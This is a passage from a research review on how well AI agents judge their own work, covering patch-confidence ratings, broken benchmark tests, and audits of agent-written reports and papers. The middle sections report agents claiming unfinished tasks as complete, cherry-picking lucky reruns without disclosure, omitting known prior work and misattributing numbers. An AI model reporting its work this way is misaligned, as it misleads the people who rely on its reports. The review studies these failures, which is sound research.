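Claude's average rating jumped from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% once the patch was finished. The rater may treat unfinished work as faulty, or the wording of the request may have mattered, since the rater was asked about "signs of confusion" during the work but not afterwards. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The earlier fall in ratings may also depend on who gives them. When Barkan and colleagues had agents rate their own chances as they worked through SWE-bench Verified tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average.

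### Asking the rater to look for bugs

A reviewer who asks whether a patch is correct may look mainly for signs that it is. Kaddour and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt for rating finished patches. It included the line "Your job is to find problems", and the rater had to explore the code, look for flaws and report them before giving a probability.

One of the failed patches shows how this can help. OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, stores the identifiers that other collections use for the same book. The task was to make the identifier from Project Runeberg, a digital library, available in search results. The agent added it to the list of fields that the site requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer saw a small change that matched how the site handled other identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of being correct.

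The bug-finding reviewer followed the data one step further. After the search engine replies, a function called `get_doc` builds the result that the user receives, copying only the fields named in its code. The new identifier was not among them, so the site would drop it even if the search engine returned it. This reviewer gave the patch 25%.

The difference of 60 points in this example is much larger than the average effect:

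| Model | Mean rating, ordinary prompt | Mean rating, bug-finding prompt | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 61% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 62% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 47% | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The bug-finding prompt made every model less overconfident, but all remained overconfident by 20 to 40 points. The share of failed patches rated at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. Each review took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

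### Better judgment or just lower numbers?

When most patches fail, anything that lowers the ratings will improve their calibration, even if it doesn't help the rater recognise bad patches. A prompt that took 12 points off every rating would have this effect. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far ratings fell for patches that passed the tests with how far they fell for those that failed.

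| Model | Average fall, patches that passed | Average fall, patches that failed | *p*-value for the difference | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered ratings of good and bad patches almost equally, so it seems to have added no information. For Gemini and Claude, ratings fell more for bad patches than for good ones, as they would if the models' judgment had improved. With 22 and 27 successes, though, neither difference is statistically significant, so the paper's claim that bug-finding gives these two models "genuinely better signal" is plausible but unproven.

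If a prompt only lowers the ratings, a formula can do the same with less computation. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary ratings to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. However, the paper doesn't mention a separate set of tasks for fitting the formula. If the formula was fitted and tested on the same 100 tasks, it would match the average success rate almost automatically. Every corrected rating would be close to GPT's 35% success rate, so an ECE near zero would be almost guaranteed.

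The error would be larger on new tasks. Even if the formula gave every patch the same rating, chance differences between one set of 100 tasks and another would typically produce an ECE of about 0.05. That is still far better than 0.30, so although recalibration can't identify which patches to reject, it probably gives GPT a lower ECE than the bug-finding prompt does, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

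*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit with confidence scores computed from token probabilities. It reports a skill score, which compares a set of ratings with the best constant rating:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

Here ȳ is the overall success rate. A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ratings are no better than giving every program a rating of ȳ. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, recalibration greatly improved the Brier scores, but the skill scores stayed near zero, with the highest at about 0.01 to 0.02.

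Combining ratings can also improve calibration at the expense of discrimination, or the reverse. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of GPT's ratings from before and after the work, which gave an ECE of 0.32, down from 0.42 for the later rating alone, and about the same AUROC. Taking the higher rating gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the experiment, but an overconfidence gap of 44 points.

Reviewers may benefit more from better evidence than from being stricter. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models review patches written by GPT-5.4. When the reviewers had to give structured evidence that nobody checked, they caught more faulty patches but also rejected more good ones. When they received the results of the official tests, five of the six caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer good ones. This is partly because the same tests decided which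 patches were correct, so the result shows what is possible with perfect evidence. The raters in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues had no test results and couldn't produce any.

### Do models favour their own patches?

Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether a model overrates a patch because it wrote the patch itself. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each rated their own patches and the other's.

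| Rater | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by similar amounts. The researchers interpret this as self-preference in GPT and the opposite in Gemini. But GPT solved 35% of the 100 tasks and Gemini solved 22%, so the ratings may simply reflect that GPT's patches were better.

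Self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, because Gemini gave its highest ratings to another company's model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer higher when it appears in their own message. The two results are compatible, because their study changed the apparent author of an answer and this test changed the actual author.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence exceeded their success rate, and proposes that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. This can't fully explain the results on SWE-bench Pro, because the ratings were already between 64% and 99% before the agents started work, when they had no patch to justify.

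### How much of the gap comes from broken tasks?

All of these comparisons rely on hidden tests that often give wrong results. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. If the sample of 100 tasks was typical, about 30 of them were broken.

The table below recalculates each model's success rate under two assumptions, both of which treat all 30 broken tasks as measured failures. The figures in brackets are the remaining overconfidence gaps, in points, if the average ratings stay the same.

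| Assumption | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests were always right | 35% (+38) | 22% (+55) | 27% (+34) |
| Leave out the broken tasks | 50% (+23) | 31% (+46) | 39% (+22) |
| The model really solved every broken task | 65% (+8) | 52% (+25) | 57% (+4) |

Leaving out the broken tasks narrows the gap by between a sixth and two fifths. The result is the same if the models solved broken tasks as often as sound ones, because GPT would then have solved half of each.

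The last row is an extreme case in which GPT solved all 30 broken tasks but only 35 of the 70 sound ones. In that case, Gemini was still clearly overconfident, but the gaps for GPT and Claude are small enough for sampling error to matter. A random sample could easily contain 38 broken tasks instead of 30, which would eliminate both gaps.

Other faults make the gap look too small. Some tests are too lenient and pass incomplete work. OpenAI's engineers most often chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its AI agents did so in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. The audit also found the opposite fault in a task whose tests had copied a bug from the original project, so any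 agent that fixed the bug would fail.

Leaving aside lenient tests, about 23% to 25% of the tasks have a main fault that could cause correct work to fail, though not all of these faults do so every time. OpenAI reports that the best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. The first two rows of the table are therefore more realistic than the last, and every model probably still has a gap of 20 points or more.

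Broken tests also affect the AUROC. If a test fails a correct patch, a rater that rightly gave the patch a high rating seems to have made a mistake. Suppose that a share *m* of the measured failures were really successes, and that raters scored them like any other success. Then the measured AUROC is a mixture of the true one, *A*, and a coin toss:

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-m)A + \tfrac{1}{2}m$$

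GPT had 65 measured failures. If it really solved half of the 30 broken tasks, *m* is 15/65, and the AUROC of its ratings of finished patches rises from 0.58 to 0.60. If it solved all 30, that AUROC rises to 0.65, and the AUROC of its ratings before the work rises from 0.62 to 0.72. The raters may therefore have been better at recognising good work than the published figures suggest. Faulty tests would affect both sets of ratings, though, so they don't explain why the raters did no better after seeing the patch.

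### Results from newer models

OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80% of its tasks can't be overconfident by more than 20 points on average, so measuring overconfidence in newer models requires harder tasks. Two experiments from late 2026 use harder tasks, but neither repeats the full comparison of ratings before, during and after the work.

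*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as configuring a server. It asked each model to estimate its chance of success before starting, then measured its success rate over 32 attempts at each task.

| Model | Overconfidence, TBLite (easier) | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +13 points | +15 points |
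| Tmax-9B | +22 points | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +38 points | +41 points |

GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer. GLM's smaller gap partly reflects its higher success rate, but one task shows a more basic problem with the small models' ratings. GLM and Qwen both gave themselves an 88% chance of getting an authentication service to work, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen in none.

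Suvarna and colleagues also had the models choose the best of 32 finished attempts at the same task. To choose well, a model has to judge the attempts themselves, since the task's difficulty is the same for all of them. Choosing at random scores 0% on their measure, and choosing a successful attempt whenever there is one scores 100%. When choosing among its own attempts, GLM scored 74% on the easier benchmark and 52% on the harder one, while Qwen scored 28% and 41%. A capable model can tell some of its good attempts from its bad ones. Unlike the raters on SWE-bench Pro, these models saw a log of the commands and their output, which often includes error messages and test results.

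*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 26 engineering tasks that each allow 4 to 18 hours of work. Agents can test their work on the cases provided, but their score depends on hidden cases. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 100 matches an estimate of the best achievable result. After its run, each model read its own log and predicted its score on the hidden cases.

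All 14 models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The ranges they gave should have contained the true score 80% of the time, but did so in only 55% of runs. The benchmark makes overconfidence somewhat more likely, because its developers rejected tasks on which leading models already did well.

Most of the error came from agents trusting the tests they could see. Solutions scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, while the models expected a drop of only 5.5. Models forecast scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33 on two tasks, detecting faults in bearings from machines that weren't in the data and filling gaps in satellite images of new regions. In half of all runs, the agent mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

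The forecasts were more useful for comparing attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. As with GLM, the forecasts gave some indication of which attempt was better, even though they were inaccurate about how good it was.

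## Do agents' reports of finished work hold up when checked?

People who give work to an agent usually read what it returns, such as a completion message, a summary of results or a full paper, and rarely ask it for a probability of success. In recent tests of research agents, many of these reports claimed more than the agents had achieved, and readers could not have known this without seeing the underlying files. Agents assessed their work better when they had to review their own papers as a critic would. In one experiment, these reviews never recommended acceptance.

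An agent's report can mislead in several ways. The agent may make an honest misjudgement, reporting everything relevant but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. It may report selectively, making only true statements but leaving out something the reader needs, such as nine failed attempts before the one that worked. Or it may make a knowingly false claim, which contradicts something it had already established.

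These faults require different evidence to detect. A failed hidden test is enough to show that a claim of success was wrong. To find an omission, a reviewer needs a log of the work, and to show that the agent had noticed the problem, the reviewer also needs the agent's written reasoning.

### Claims that a task is complete

The most extreme result comes from a test of only eight tasks. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an agent in the 2025 study EviBound claimed success on all eight, and checks confirmed none. Instructions alone did not prevent the false claims. The gap between claimed and confirmed success closed only when the researchers built verification into the system. Eight tasks are too few to estimate the general rate of false claims well. Even if the tasks were typical, an agent that made false claims 63% of the time would have a 2.5% chance of making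 eight in a row.

"False completion rate" can also mean two things. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, and reports success on 90, including all 60 that it solved:

$$\frac{\text{false claims}}{\text{all claims of success}} = \frac{30}{90} = 33\%, \qquad \frac{\text{false claims}}{\text{all failures}} = \frac{30}{40} = 75\%$$

The 33% figure is relevant to a user who has just read a claim of success, and the 75% figure is relevant to someone who wants to know whether the agent admits failure.

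The first figure can fall just because an agent solves more tasks, even if the agent still reports every failure as a success. Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam can fall for the same reason.

### Claims of a new discovery

Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a discovery in machine learning, and found that their write-ups exaggerated what they had done. In the test, called InnovationEval, agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work on one of the chips used to train models) and no internet access.

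Epoch compared the two models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Sol did best. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that the task's rules allowed achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

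Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest of all the models, but Owen and Bye attribute that score mostly to memory, so it doesn't count as a discovery.

| Model | What the write-up conveyed | What Epoch found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new method with a clear gain | A small gain from existing methods, inflated by undisclosed reruns |
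| Claude Fable 5 | A new method with a gain | No gain; it mentioned its reruns only in passing |
| GPT-6 Astra | A method with no stated link to earlier work | A partial reconstruction of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One substantive change as the main novelty | The change contributed little to the score |

The reruns deserve a closer look, because they can make a useless method appear to work. Training runs vary by chance. Suppose that an agent's method is exactly as good as the existing one, that someone runs the existing method once, and that the agent runs its own *n* times and reports the best result. All *n* + 1 runs are equally likely to come out on top, so

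$$P(\text{the useless method appears better}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If two systems are equally good, a single run of one has a 50% chance of outscoring a single run of the other, but the best of nine runs has a 90% chance. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of nine will also be about 1.5 points above the mean, on average.

Choosing a different run for each dataset inflates the result more than choosing one run for all of them. With four datasets that chance affects independently, picking the run with the best average adds about 0.7 points, while picking the best run for each dataset adds 1.5 points to every score. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the Epoch test, reports that the agents chose separately for each dataset.

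Epoch had the models' written reasoning, which gives unusually good evidence of what they had noticed. Both Fable 5 and Sol recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Astra searched the code it had been given for "SDPO" and then left SDPO out of its write-up.

This is strong evidence of selective reporting but weaker evidence of deliberate deception. Owen and Bye say they can't tell whether the reruns reflect intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and they note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A model might recognise a problem at one point in a long project and fail to account for it when writing the report, although this would not excuse the report.

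The test has covered only one innovation so far, and Epoch describes the results as early. The results show how these reports went wrong, but not how often research agents exaggerate in general.

### Papers checked against the agents' own records

A larger test found that most agent-written papers did not match the work behind them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote papers on 15 such problems, in fields including quantum computing and plasma physics. The agents received rules of conduct in advance. One rule was that every number in the paper had to trace back to an entry in the logs.

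Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent had never done, mismatches between the paper and the code, and numbers that didn't match the logs. GPT-6 Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass, GPT-5.6 Sol had six and Claude Opus 5.5 had four. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

The agents had opportunities to find these problems. Whenever one stopped, the researchers restarted it in the same workspace and asked it to assess the state of its work, until it judged its submission complete or had been restarted five times. Lee and colleagues list lenient self-checking as one of the agents' recurring weaknesses.

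The standard behind the figure of 114 was demanding, because a single failed item failed the whole paper. If each paper had 20 items and a 95% chance of passing each one independently, only 36% of papers would pass. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, the model whose own papers did best, although it graded each paper four times.

To test the judge's influence, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so Astra's lead probably isn't just due to a preference for its own work. But it passed twice as many papers as the original judge. Doubling the passes across the whole benchmark would raise them from 21 to 42 and still leave 93 papers failing. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with the original judge on scientific quality in about two thirds of cases.

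Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numerical claims in 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results from the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might report 91% accuracy for a new method when the agent had got 91% on an easier dataset.

A check that only searches the files for the reported number would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in their data. They built a checker that also compares the text around the number with the labels in the files. It certified 85 claims, and people could trace 78 of them to the right source.

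The checker was much less useful for finding false claims, because people could also trace most of the claims it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims than the checker did, but it accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

These results show more about where the numbers came from than about why agents put them in the wrong place. An agent may lose track of its files during a long project, or it may choose the most flattering number available. Counting how often the errors make the agent's results look better could help distinguish these explanations. Careless copying should produce errors in both directions, while selection should produce mostly favourable ones. Even if the errors were overwhelmingly favourable, that wouldn't show whether the agent had noticed the pattern.

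Signs of open cheating were rare, and checks for results typed into the code, borrowed outside code or leaked test data almost never found a violation. According to Inc. Russia, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each submitted two papers with results written in advance, which would be four of the 135 papers. Typing a result into the code is harder to explain as a misjudgement than copying the wrong row of a table.

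### Agents that rejected their own papers

Agents can be far more critical of their work when they have to act as reviewers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that TabPFN, a model for tabular data, was built to handle. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

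For self-review, a separate run of the same model received only the finished paper, a conference review form, and instructions to judge the paper as a qualified referee would. The agents also sent drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. At the end, an author of each original paper reviewed the agent's version.

| Reviewer | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's self-reviews | 1 reject, 3 weak rejects | 10 weak rejects |
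| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 2 accepts | 2 accepts |
| Author of the original paper | Reject (2 out of 6) | Strong reject (1 out of 6) |

The self-reviews found many of the faults that the experts found. Both the self-review and the expert review of the personas paper criticised the traits as hand-picked, doubted one of the measures and complained about the writing. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviews objected that a few failures can't establish this.

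However, the agents judged their papers less harshly than the experts did. In the last self-review of each paper, they gave it 4 out of 10, a weak reject. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble setting priorities, because they listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones. In the personas run, the listed weaknesses rose from 10 to 20 over four reviews, while the score rose from 3 to 4.

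The agents also made poor use of the reviews. When a review challenged the basis of the research, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the data or the method. In their final reports, they cited the Stanford tool's acceptances as important context, even though the tool was their most lenient reviewer and their own reviews disagreed with it.

Other parts of the reporting held up well. At the original deadline, the agents stated in their completion reports that their self-reviews had ended in a weak reject, and described what they would do with more time. The researchers read the logs and all the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents tended to start with more marketable claims and drop them when the evidence contradicted them.

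Helper agents misreported or invented results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. The project's collaborators had expected worse. Before seeing any results, seven of 11 predicted that the agent would cherry-pick its results, and four predicted that it would misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded.

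The experiment can't show that the self-reviews were accurate. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The overlap in specific criticisms is some evidence of judgment, since a reviewer that rejected every paper for generic reasons would be less likely to find the same faults as an expert. A useful next step would be to mix the human authors' papers with the agents' and see whether the self-reviewer gives the human ones higher scores.

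The human verdicts have limits too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. In their essay on the project, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on AI automating its own development, which could have influenced the work. These limits might explain part of the difference between a weak reject and a strong one, but not why the agents' own reviewer also rejected every draft.

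These agents reported their work more faithfully than those in the Epoch test, possibly because their goal was different. Epoch's agents had to beat a score, which rewards lucky reruns, while a paper can report a negative result. The agents in this project also had a separate reviewer and instructions to check their helpers' results. But the models and tasks differed as well, and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

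### Would the same analysis give the same answer again?

An agent's report on a dataset describes one analysis, and a second run might reach a different conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could tell how typical a result was. They gave the agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

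The researchers ran each analysis 100 times, with small changes that should not affect the conclusion, such as adding irrelevant columns. They ran it another 100 times after shuffling the values in every column, which destroys any real relationship in the data. For each of the 11 questions, at least one run on the real data gave a yes, but a yes was well supported for only five when all the runs were considered together.

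A supervising agent then read the code and conclusion from a run. It estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer if they made slightly different but reasonable choices. If 20 of 100 other runs gave a more positive answer, the correct estimate was 20.

The estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the results of the actual reruns on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, so they accounted for roughly 12% and 3% of the variation in how the runs ranked. A user who relied on the estimates would have little idea whether a particular report was a fluke.

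Almost all the estimates were between 30 and 70. This is reasonable for a supervisor that knows little, though Rewolinski and colleagues treat it as hedging. Ties aside, on average half of the other runs will score higher than the one being judged, so 50 is the best answer for a supervisor with no information. The real problem is the weak correlation, which can't come from the supervisor misjudging which datasets are difficult, because each run is compared with other runs of the same analysis. By contrast, the coding agents in the SWE-bench Pro experiment could predict some successes just by recognising which tasks were hard.

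These estimates show whether a conclusion is stable, not whether it is true, since an agent could make the same mistake in all 100 runs. Shuffled data provide a partial check because any relationship the agent reports there must be false. The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship in shuffled data. In some cases it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable result. Picking the most favourable result resembles the choice of lucky reruns in the Epoch test.

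Human analyses vary too. In an earlier project, 29 teams of analysts studied the red-card question with the same data. About 76% of their reports supported a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs, and the teams' conclusions varied more. Some of the instability therefore comes from the question rather than the agent. Someone who reads only one report, from a person or an agent, will underestimate how much the conclusions vary.

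### Companies' ratings of their own agents

AI companies now publish estimates of how much of their research can be done by agents. According to Anthropic's index of research automation, published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made these ratings, so Claude was rating its own work.

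If Claude rates Claude's work too generously, the 26% is too high. A constant bias wouldn't affect the rise since February, but part of the rise could come from the model becoming more generous. The outside tests of Claude models by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues don't settle whether the ratings are too generous, because they used complete research projects, while the index also covers the many smaller jobs that make up a company's research.

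OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These are also a company's own measurements, but they include failures as well as successes, and the differences between tasks are useful to anyone deciding what to delegate. The results depend on what counts as success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

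Either company could measure the error in its ratings by drawing a random sample of finished tasks and having outside researchers grade them without seeing the original ratings. With 200 tasks and a true success rate near 50%, the researchers' estimate would usually fall within about 7 percentage points of the true rate. They would need the logs and code as well as the agents' summaries, because in Epoch's test Sol left its reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned its own only in passing.

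## Do models know how capable they are overall?

Recent models seem to rate their own general ability inaccurately, and in early tests they rated it too low. On single tasks they more often rate themselves too high, and the same model can make both mistakes.

### Name, version and capability score

In December, Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026). He describes the findings as quick experimental results. He reached the models through OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models, and left out the system prompt. Chat services place these instructions before the user's first message, and they normally include the model's name. Each model could make several guesses and weight each one. The weights didn't have to add up to 100%, so they show which names a model favoured but aren't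 proper probabilities.

The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). Some models get even the family wrong. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt in Chinese, and Kimi K2.5 answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude.

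Variengien also had models estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, even though Haiku is Anthropic's smallest tier and the weaker of the two.

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A new leading model that assumed it was about as good as the best models of a year earlier would therefore underestimate its score by about 14 points. That error is much larger than the uncertainty in the index, whose 90% interval for OpenAI's o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7. A model's knowledge of which models are best also goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with leaders holding it for a median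 of about seven weeks.

Models' estimates of their own capabilities barely changed when Variengien gave them free access to the web and let them write code to test themselves. Most of the small change came from models working out when their training text ended and assuming they must have been released after that date. That inference doesn't depend on how well they did on their tests.

Solving a problem gives a model little evidence about its ECI unless it also has data on which other models can solve it. A more informative self-test would use benchmark questions with published results. If a model solved 70% of a set on which models with an ECI of 150 solve 30%, it could conclude that its own ECI was well above 150. It might have seen some of the answers in training, but that would raise its estimate, not lower it.

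The models could also have guessed low because they were unfamiliar with the ECI scale. A model might have a fair idea of what it can do without knowing which score that corresponds to. Web access makes this explanation less likely, since the current scores are public, but doesn't rule it out.

Whether a model underrates its general ability also depends on the measure used. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A model that underestimates its ECI score might therefore still be right to rate itself as unable to do an Epoch employee's job.

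*The Self-Assessment* (2026), a survey of 23 models, gives a small example of how loosely self-descriptions can match behaviour. Its publisher, The Stochastic Parrot, describes its site as machine-run. Five models named the wrong company as their maker when first asked. Across 21 models, self-ratings for holding firm under pressure had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the site's own measurements, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7.

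### A questionnaire written for people

In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure people's general confidence in their abilities. It has ten statements about coping with problems, including one that the person can solve any hard problem with enough effort. The model rates each statement from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true), so totals run from 10 to 40.

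Each model filled in the questionnaire once without doing any task. In separate sessions, it filled it in after three mathematics questions, after three common-sense questions, and after summarising an interview, a news text and a medical note. These are the totals:

| Model | No task | Mathematics | Common sense | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 26 |
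| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 22 | 22 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 | 30 | 26 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 19 | 31 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 19 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The ratings were very stable across repeats. The researchers gave each version three times, and 380 of the 400 ratings were identical every time. Reordering the statements changed only one of the 40 totals.

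Doing a task first could change a model's total self-rating a lot. Qwen3-30B gave itself the lowest possible total with no task and 30 after three mathematics questions. Qwen3-4B gave itself 19 after the mathematics questions and 31 after the common-sense questions, though it answered all of them correctly.

All the other models also got perfect scores on those two tasks, so the tasks can't show whether better models rate themselves higher. Models with questionnaire totals as different as 18 and 31 were equally accurate. Neither total is clearly wrong, since the questionnaire is about coping with adversity and unexpected events, not answering mathematics questions.

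The summaries varied in quality. Most errors were in summaries of the medical note, but Grok 4 and GPT-4o also missed details in at least one of the other texts. Grok 4 had the highest total self-rating after this task and GPT-4o had one of the lower ones, so the ratings did not clearly indicate which models had made these additional errors. But the study used only three texts per model, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship between self-ratings and summary quality.

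Jackson and colleagues also point to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where a Gemini model did best and Grok scored below 5%. Their self-ratings after the mathematics task were in the opposite order. This comparison matches the models by product name, so the versions may differ.

### What the questionnaire can measure

The models' average total was 23.6, compared with 29.6 for people. National averages for people range from 20.2 in Japan to 33.2 in Costa Rica, which reflects how people in different cultures describe themselves at least as much as what they can do. The models' lower average therefore shouldn't be read as underconfidence. Jackson and colleagues give the models' standard deviation as 9.78, which would make them far more varied than people (5.32), but the model totals in their table have a standard deviation of about 5.

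Individual statements show why a capable model might score low. The models' average rating was between 1.1 and 1.2, close to the minimum, for a statement about finding ways to get what you want when someone opposes you. It was 3.4 to 3.7 for a statement about usually finding several solutions to a problem. A chat model trained to defer to people has good reason to reject the first statement, however capable it is. Rating it 1 instead of 4 lowers a model's score by three points, half the difference between the models' average score and the human average.

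Other statements assume that the person answering makes an effort or stays calm. Qwen3-30B, when it had done no task, treated effort as inapplicable to a computer program, while GPT-5 interpreted it as its capacity to work through a problem. Their totals, 10 and 27, reflect these different interpretations and cannot be compared as ratings of ability.

The researchers also asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" When models changed their ratings, the total fell by 1.3 points on average. Jackson and colleagues suggest that some of the first ratings were slightly overconfident, but acknowledge that the models may have been deferring to the user. After three such questions, Gemma 3 27B's total fell from 21 to 10, the lowest possible. This looks more like deference than careful reconsideration.

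The questionnaire can show that models differ consistently in how they describe themselves, and that doing a task first changes their descriptions. Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude that the scores reflect communication style more than competence. The questionnaire can't show overconfidence, because no total score corresponds to a success rate. Psychologists value the scale because people's scores are related to outcomes such as resilience and proactive behaviour at work. Before it could be as useful for models, researchers would have to find that models' scores are related to their audited performance, across many more models and harder tasks.

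### Knowing which tasks a model is good at

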